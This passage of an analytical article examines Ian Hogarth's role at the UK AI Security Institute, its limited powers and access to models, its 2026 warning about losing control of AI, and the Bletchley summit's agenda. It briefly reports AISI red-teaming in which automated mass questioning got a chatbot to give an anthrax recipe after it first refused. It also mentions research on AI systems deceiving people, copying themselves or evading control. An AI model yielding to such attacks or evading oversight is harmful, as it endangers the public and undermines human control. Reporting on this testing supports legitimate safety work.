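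The sales settle the crudest suspicion, that he would use the office to enrich himself through Anthropic, but critics could still object to other parts of the arrangement. Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope, and to give up any direct economic interest in them. But there is an exception for collective funds in which he is only a minority, passive investor, so he could still benefit a little if such a company did well.

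Much also depends on which holdings count as "in scope". Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI companies, but the register names only five holdings that he sold or gave up the benefit of. According to the register, officials considered his other declared interests unrelated to AISI's work, but it does not list them, so outsiders cannot check whether any of those companies might gain from what AISI does.

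Information is harder to police than shares. Hogarth promised not to pass on anything confidential he learned as chair, and to stay out of procurement decisions where he had a financial interest. He can keep both promises and still know more than other investors. If he learns what an unreleased model can do, he cannot forget it when deciding whether to back a start-up that the model might make obsolete, even one outside AISI's scope. There is no sign in the register or the reporting that he has misused such knowledge, but only leaving Plural would have removed the problem.

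The main requirements also don't cover what Hogarth may do after leaving, which could matter. In a 2026 letter published by the UK Parliament, MPs raised concern that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role after advising the prime minister on AI.

### A job without brakes

Hogarth called for a slower race in the essay, but his new job gave him no power to slow it. AISI tests AI systems, does research and advises governments. It cannot license a model, halt its training or keep it off the market.

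In one such test, described by The Star, four AISI experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. In another test, AISI broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the faults. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

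At first the work also had a different emphasis from the essay. Hogarth told TIME in 2023 that the Taskforce would put near-term risks first, such as AI that helped people carry out cyberattacks or design dangerous pathogens. But the programme still covered the larger danger he had written about. His second progress report that year, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, listed deceptive behaviour by AI among the subjects on which the Taskforce had found research partners. By mid-2026, after the change from "Safety" to "Security" in its name, the AI Security Institute was also studying whether AI systems could copy themselves, manipulate people or otherwise evade control, according to its website.

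The Taskforce could not match the companies' spending. OpenAI had raised $300 million in one funding round in April 2023, more than twice the Taskforce's £100 million budget. Hogarth acknowledged that companies were spending $100 million on one training run, but argued that safety research needed much less capital. AISI's funding was generous for a public body, at £66 million a year by mid-2026. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put AISI's annual budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart.

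Access to the models was a more serious difficulty. In June 2023 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised the government "early or priority access", but two months later Hogarth would not tell TIME what access, if any, the government had obtained. The following year a committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access.

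By 2026 AISI's position was much stronger. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public that April because of the model's hacking ability, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. It is less certain how much access AISI has to the companies' internal work. AISI says on its website that it has "privileged access to their development approaches", while The Star reported that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train the best models. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods with AISI but not their training methods.

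The access remains voluntary, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *A troubling rogue AI incident*. A company that dislikes AISI's findings could stop sharing its models. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, wanted safety evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships, and warned that superficial checks could lead to AI systems being declared safe too early. AISI's record of finding faults in every model suggests that its dependence on the companies has not made it timid. But it keeps much of its research private, so the public cannot tell which findings it has left unpublished.

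Slowing the race would take penalties as well as inspection. AISI can improve the chance of spotting a dangerous model, but the only penalties it can bring are bad publicity and the possibility that ministers will act on its advice. Hogarth's defenders can reasonably answer that a government needs to know how to measure dangerous abilities before it can write a law about them, and in 2023 no government had much capacity to measure them.

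Ministers have been slow to give AISI more powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Ministers gave the House of Lords much the same answer in October, in response to a question about binding regulatory functions that Parallel Parliament also recorded. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would consider a law to force testing before release if it proved necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. That year MPs also asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

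### AISI's warning of November 2026

It is unclear whether Hogarth still chairs AISI. His last listed term ended on 9 December 2025, but the department had not updated the register since February of that year, so it could not have shown a renewal. He seems to have stayed on, because The Star described him as chair in May 2026 and AISI's website still named him in June. The government does not appear to have announced a renewal or a departure. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), which announced her appointment in September, does not name the chair.

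Other people speak for the institute on its most important business. On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which Hogarth did not sign. While working for Sunak in 2023, de Zoete had helped conceive AISI and organise the Bletchley summit.

The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that existing safety techniques had significant limitations and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought that recursive self-improvement without human involvement had come much closer in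 recent months.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the next day, explains the concern that if AI speeds up its own development, new abilities may arrive before anyone has measured them, judged the risks or tested safeguards. It also says that progress could slow instead.

This is close to what Hogarth feared in 2023, and officials who test the models are now saying it. They were more cautious than he was. In the reported passages, they refer to "significant consequences for harm", while his essay raised the possibility of human extinction.

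Burnham quoted the directors' conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and said the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point, though he added that the outlook was not "all doom". Self (2026) reported in *Burnham* that he wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. His other principles included transparency and independent verification of how companies develop AI. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier and planned to call Altman.

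Burnham plans to make AI the main subject of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies, and hopes its members will sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. The United States may be the hardest to persuade. President Donald Trump has made beating China in AI a national priority, and in September he said the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act, but the reports of his evidence mention no new legal powers for AISI before then.

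## Did the essay's view of AI risk drive the Bletchley summit?

The first global AI Safety Summit would probably have happened, with much the same focus, if Hogarth had never written his essay, though he had some influence as chair of the Taskforce that helped prepare the meeting. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint declaration with the European Union. Campaigners complained that the organisers cared too much about speculative catastrophes and too little about the discrimination, job insecurity and misinformation that AI was already causing. Hogarth had warned of such a catastrophe in April, so his role in the preparations made it easy to suspect that his view of the risks had set the agenda.

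### The complaint about present harms

On 30 October more than 100 organisations and experts sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a "missed opportunity". They included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the TUC, Britain's trade union federation. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quoted their complaint that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most, while the corporations building "frontier" systems sought to shape the rules. The signatories saw the real dangers of AI as algorithms sacking workers, lenders profiling loan applicants by postcode, and police forces relying on discredited predictions of crime.

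City A.M.'s *Obsessing about the existential risk of god-like AI misses the point* quoted someone at the Conservative Party conference as saying that "you have to say it's about life and death" to get people round the table. Its writer thought the summit's organisers had done that. The article argued that most people will encounter AI at work, and that automation can bring more and better jobs if governments and employers prepare for it. It also warned that an agenda dominated by digital giants risked a "regulatory hijack".

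A ConservativeHome article was harsher. The writer called the attention to existential risk a waste of time and wanted to leave the subject to philosophers, arguing that AI was nowhere near human-level intelligence and that "god-like" AI was science fiction. But the writer also accepted that AI might help people make biological weapons, one of the summit's main subjects, so the criticism applies much better to the sessions on losing control of AI than to those on misuse. The writer's confidence about human-level intelligence also looks misplaced now.

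Speakers on a Royal Society panel on 25 October worried more about economic power. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a generative AI company, feared that competition would collapse. He said the digital economy already had one dominant search engine and three or four cloud providers, and that AI could concentrate wealth further. Gina Neff of Cambridge University said that questions about monopoly and who benefits from AI were not up for discussion at Bletchley. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch and Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute drew attention to the rights of the people who label data for AI models.

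After the countries published their declaration, Lewis Liu, who ran Eigen Technologies, called its warning of catastrophic harm "doom mongering". In City A.M.'s *AI*, he blamed lobbying by OpenAI and its peers, and said start-ups feared that large companies would stifle open-source AI.

The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) came closest to blaming Hogarth. The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, argued that the summit's priorities reflected the people running the Taskforce, and traced them to Big Tech and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It examined the connections of four people, but Hogarth was not one of them. One was Matt Clifford, whose investment company had taken money from two founders of DeepMind. The Citizens mentioned Hogarth because the government had published a rule about his conflicts of interest, and asked why the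 rule did not cover everyone else. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) published the same findings and asked the same question.

| Critic | Cites the essay? | Names Hogarth? | Uses "god-like"? | Holds responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, as quoted by Cantwell-Corn | No | No | No | The government and large AI companies |
| City A.M. (article on work) | No | No | Yes | The organisers and digital giants |
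| ConservativeHome | No | No | Yes | Believers in existential risk in Silicon Valley |
| Royal Society panel, in Computer Weekly | No | No | No | The government, some developers and the media |
| Liu, in City A.M. | No | No | No | OpenAI and its peers |
| The Citizens and Byline Times | No | Yes, over conflicts of interest | No | Big Tech and effective altruism |

None of these critics argued that ministers showed their priorities by choosing Hogarth, who had just written about human extinction. City A.M. and ConservativeHome both put "god-like" in quotation marks, which suggests that the phrase was already in circulation, and Hogarth's essay is a likely source. But people can pick up a phrase without reading the argument behind it, and its spread among opponents of the summit is weak evidence of what persuaded the organisers.

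### Who wanted a summit?

Hogarth's appointment can't explain the decision to hold the summit, because Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, eleven days before the government announced the appointment. The appointment notice already mentioned the summit, and Hogarth told potential recruits that he had "the first global conference to prepare for". The essay came out about eight weeks before Sunak's announcement and could have contributed to the decision, but so could several other things that officials mentioned at the time.

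The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited a warning from dozens of experts the previous week, recent talks among the G7 countries, and Sunak's meeting in May with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. It did not mention Hogarth or his essay. The warning was a one-sentence statement, released by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the same three companies signed it.

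Those company leaders have the best documented claim to have influenced Sunak. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that they discussed the severity of existential risk with him in May and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. It also quotes Hogarth's essay and lists him among the signatories of the March letter calling for a pause, but does not credit him with the idea of a summit. A House of Lords committee had suggested one in 2018, though its members were thinking of the ethical use of AI and thought talk of superintelligence was out of proportion. Hogarth was also not the first to bring extreme risks into British politics. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the United Nations whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators".

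The companies also helped to popularise the summit's vocabulary. In July 2023 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, and by September the government had added "Frontier" to the Taskforce's name. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that "frontier model" was a moving target that let existing products escape regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Researchers also used the term, so it doesn't prove that companies wrote the agenda. But officials chose the word "frontier" for the summit, and "God-like AI" does not appear in their statement of its scope, their programme or the declaration.

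The focus on catastrophe also can't be blamed on the companies as a group. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and wrote about it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Meta sent its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, to argue that the technology was largely benign. Martin wrote that "doomer-ism" dominated some of the discussions but by no means all of them.

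Hogarth had more opportunity to influence the summit after June. His Taskforce gave demonstrations that informed the discussions, according to a government account published by the UK Parliament, and he was one of the first speakers at the summit. But Sunak put Clifford and Jonathan Black in charge of the diplomacy, and they began talks with other countries and leading AI organisations in early September. Sunak was also committed to the subject himself. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that in October he was pressing countries to describe AI as capable of causing "catastrophic harm".

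### What was on the agenda

The introduction to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists two risks as the meeting's focus: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to follow human values and intentions. Officials left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international bodies and national policies.

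The summit's programme was broader. The version published on 16 October, also part of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), had four roundtables on risk, covering misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, loss of control, and the effects of AI on society, including bias, election disruption and global inequality. Four more were about what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The UK government's discussion paper for delegates also covered social harms alongside misuse and loss of control.

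| | Misuse | Loss of control | Social harms | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus risks in the published scope (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Main dangers in the discussion paper (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Roundtables on risk (4) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, on leaps in ability |
| Main paragraphs on risk in the declaration (2) | Shares 1 | Shares 1 | 1 | 0 |

The critics were right about the summit's stated priorities but overstated how completely it ignored present harms. The programme, which came out two weeks before the open letter, gave social harms their own roundtable. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit* that the original proposal was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity", and that the government widened it after getting feedback over the summer. The Institute for the Future of Work's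 *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023) noted, however, that work was not on the formal agenda.

One of the summit's four roundtables covered loss of control, the essay's chief fear, or two if one counts unpredictable leaps in ability. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants in the loss-of-control roundtable reached much more tentative conclusions than Hogarth did. They agreed that current models posed no existential risk and were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human control, though they could not rule it out. Participants in the session on society warned of a different "existential" threat, to democracy, human rights and equality. Scientists and officials at another roundtable warned briefly about concentrated power, which was Neff's subject.

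The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers both kinds of harm. One paragraph calls fairness, bias, privacy, human rights and deceptive content "critically important". The next deals with misuse of frontier AI and problems controlling it, and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", or mention job losses. The countries promised to cooperate on AI risks in general, but the declaration's only specific agenda for further work, on shared evidence, testing and national policies, concerns frontier AI.

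### Was the narrow scope a mistake?

The government's defence was that the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI were already working on the harms its critics cared about, and that it wanted to add to this work rather than repeat it. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* supports part of this defence. The summit included nine countries that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership, among them China, Kenya and Nigeria, which allowed a conversation about frontier AI that those groups could not have had.

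The same fact counts against leaving social harms to the existing bodies. Kenya and Nigeria had no seat in any of the organisations the government named. At the summit they could discuss frontier risks with everyone else, but they had no equivalent place to discuss the effects of biased or deceptive systems their own citizens might use. Domestic policy offered little reassurance in Britain either, where Sunak had said he would not rush to regulate and existing regulators were to handle most uses of AI. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man" for declining to impose binding rules on the companies after warning the public about them.

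Hogarth wrote in the essay that present and future harms overlapped and that both needed action. Participants at Bletchley took a similar view. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they noted that work on frontier risks did not exclude work on existing ones, and many wanted governments to tackle both at once.

This is true in principle, but ministers have limited time and money. Martin, who thought the summit was a success overall, said that in his own field, a decade or two ago, governments worried in good faith about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came. They paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day. He feared that AI policy could follow the same pattern. His example shows that a vivid threat can draw effort away from duller ones, but not that this always happens. Better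 testing of powerful models, for instance, could reveal bias as well as dangerous knowledge of biology, and Sunak said the new AI Safety Institute would look for both.

The complaint about who attended is harder to answer. In the pre-summit summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials cited 24 preparatory events with businesses, academics and civil society. But consultation beforehand is no substitute for attending, and most of the civil society groups in town met separately at the British Library. Some of the few that were invited said in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* that theirs were "the perspectives of a limited few".

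Those groups argued that research meant to guide policy must be independent of industry, and that the evidence of harm already justified mandatory transparency and testing. Their worry about companies shaping the rules resembles Hogarth's complaint in April.

### The objection from the other side

Connor Leahy, head of Conjecture, an AI safety company Hogarth had once invested in, thought the summit did too little about the risk of catastrophe. He objected that AI companies had captured the summit and would keep building god-like AI.

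Hogarth's colleague Andrea Miotti did cite the essay in connection with the summit. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) quoted its definition of God-like AI and its complaint about private companies, and urged world leaders to go much further than they planned. He wanted a global cap on the computing power used to train AI, and he attacked "responsible scaling" policies, under which companies test their models as they make them more powerful and decide for themselves what to do about the results. He argued that these policies treat a model as safe until someone shows it is dangerous, whereas the developer should have to prove it safe first. The summit nonetheless held a roundtable on responsible scaling, where participants called company policies a baseline that could not replace government standards.

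Miotti had said before the summit that an adequate one would acknowledge the risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit the scaling of AI, and that an excellent one would commit countries to ending the race. Bletchley met neither standard, but companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and the British government, with the support of the other countries present, commissioned a scientific report from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Sunak described losing control of superintelligence as the least likely of the dangers and told the public not to lose sleep over it.

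Participants in the summit's roundtable on loss of control discussed slowing down. Some said that governments might need to restrict frontier development further, or even pause some of it, and others suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it. The delegates left the more ambitious proposals for later summits in South Korea and France. By the 2025 Paris summit, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, policymakers had shifted their focus away from existential risk.
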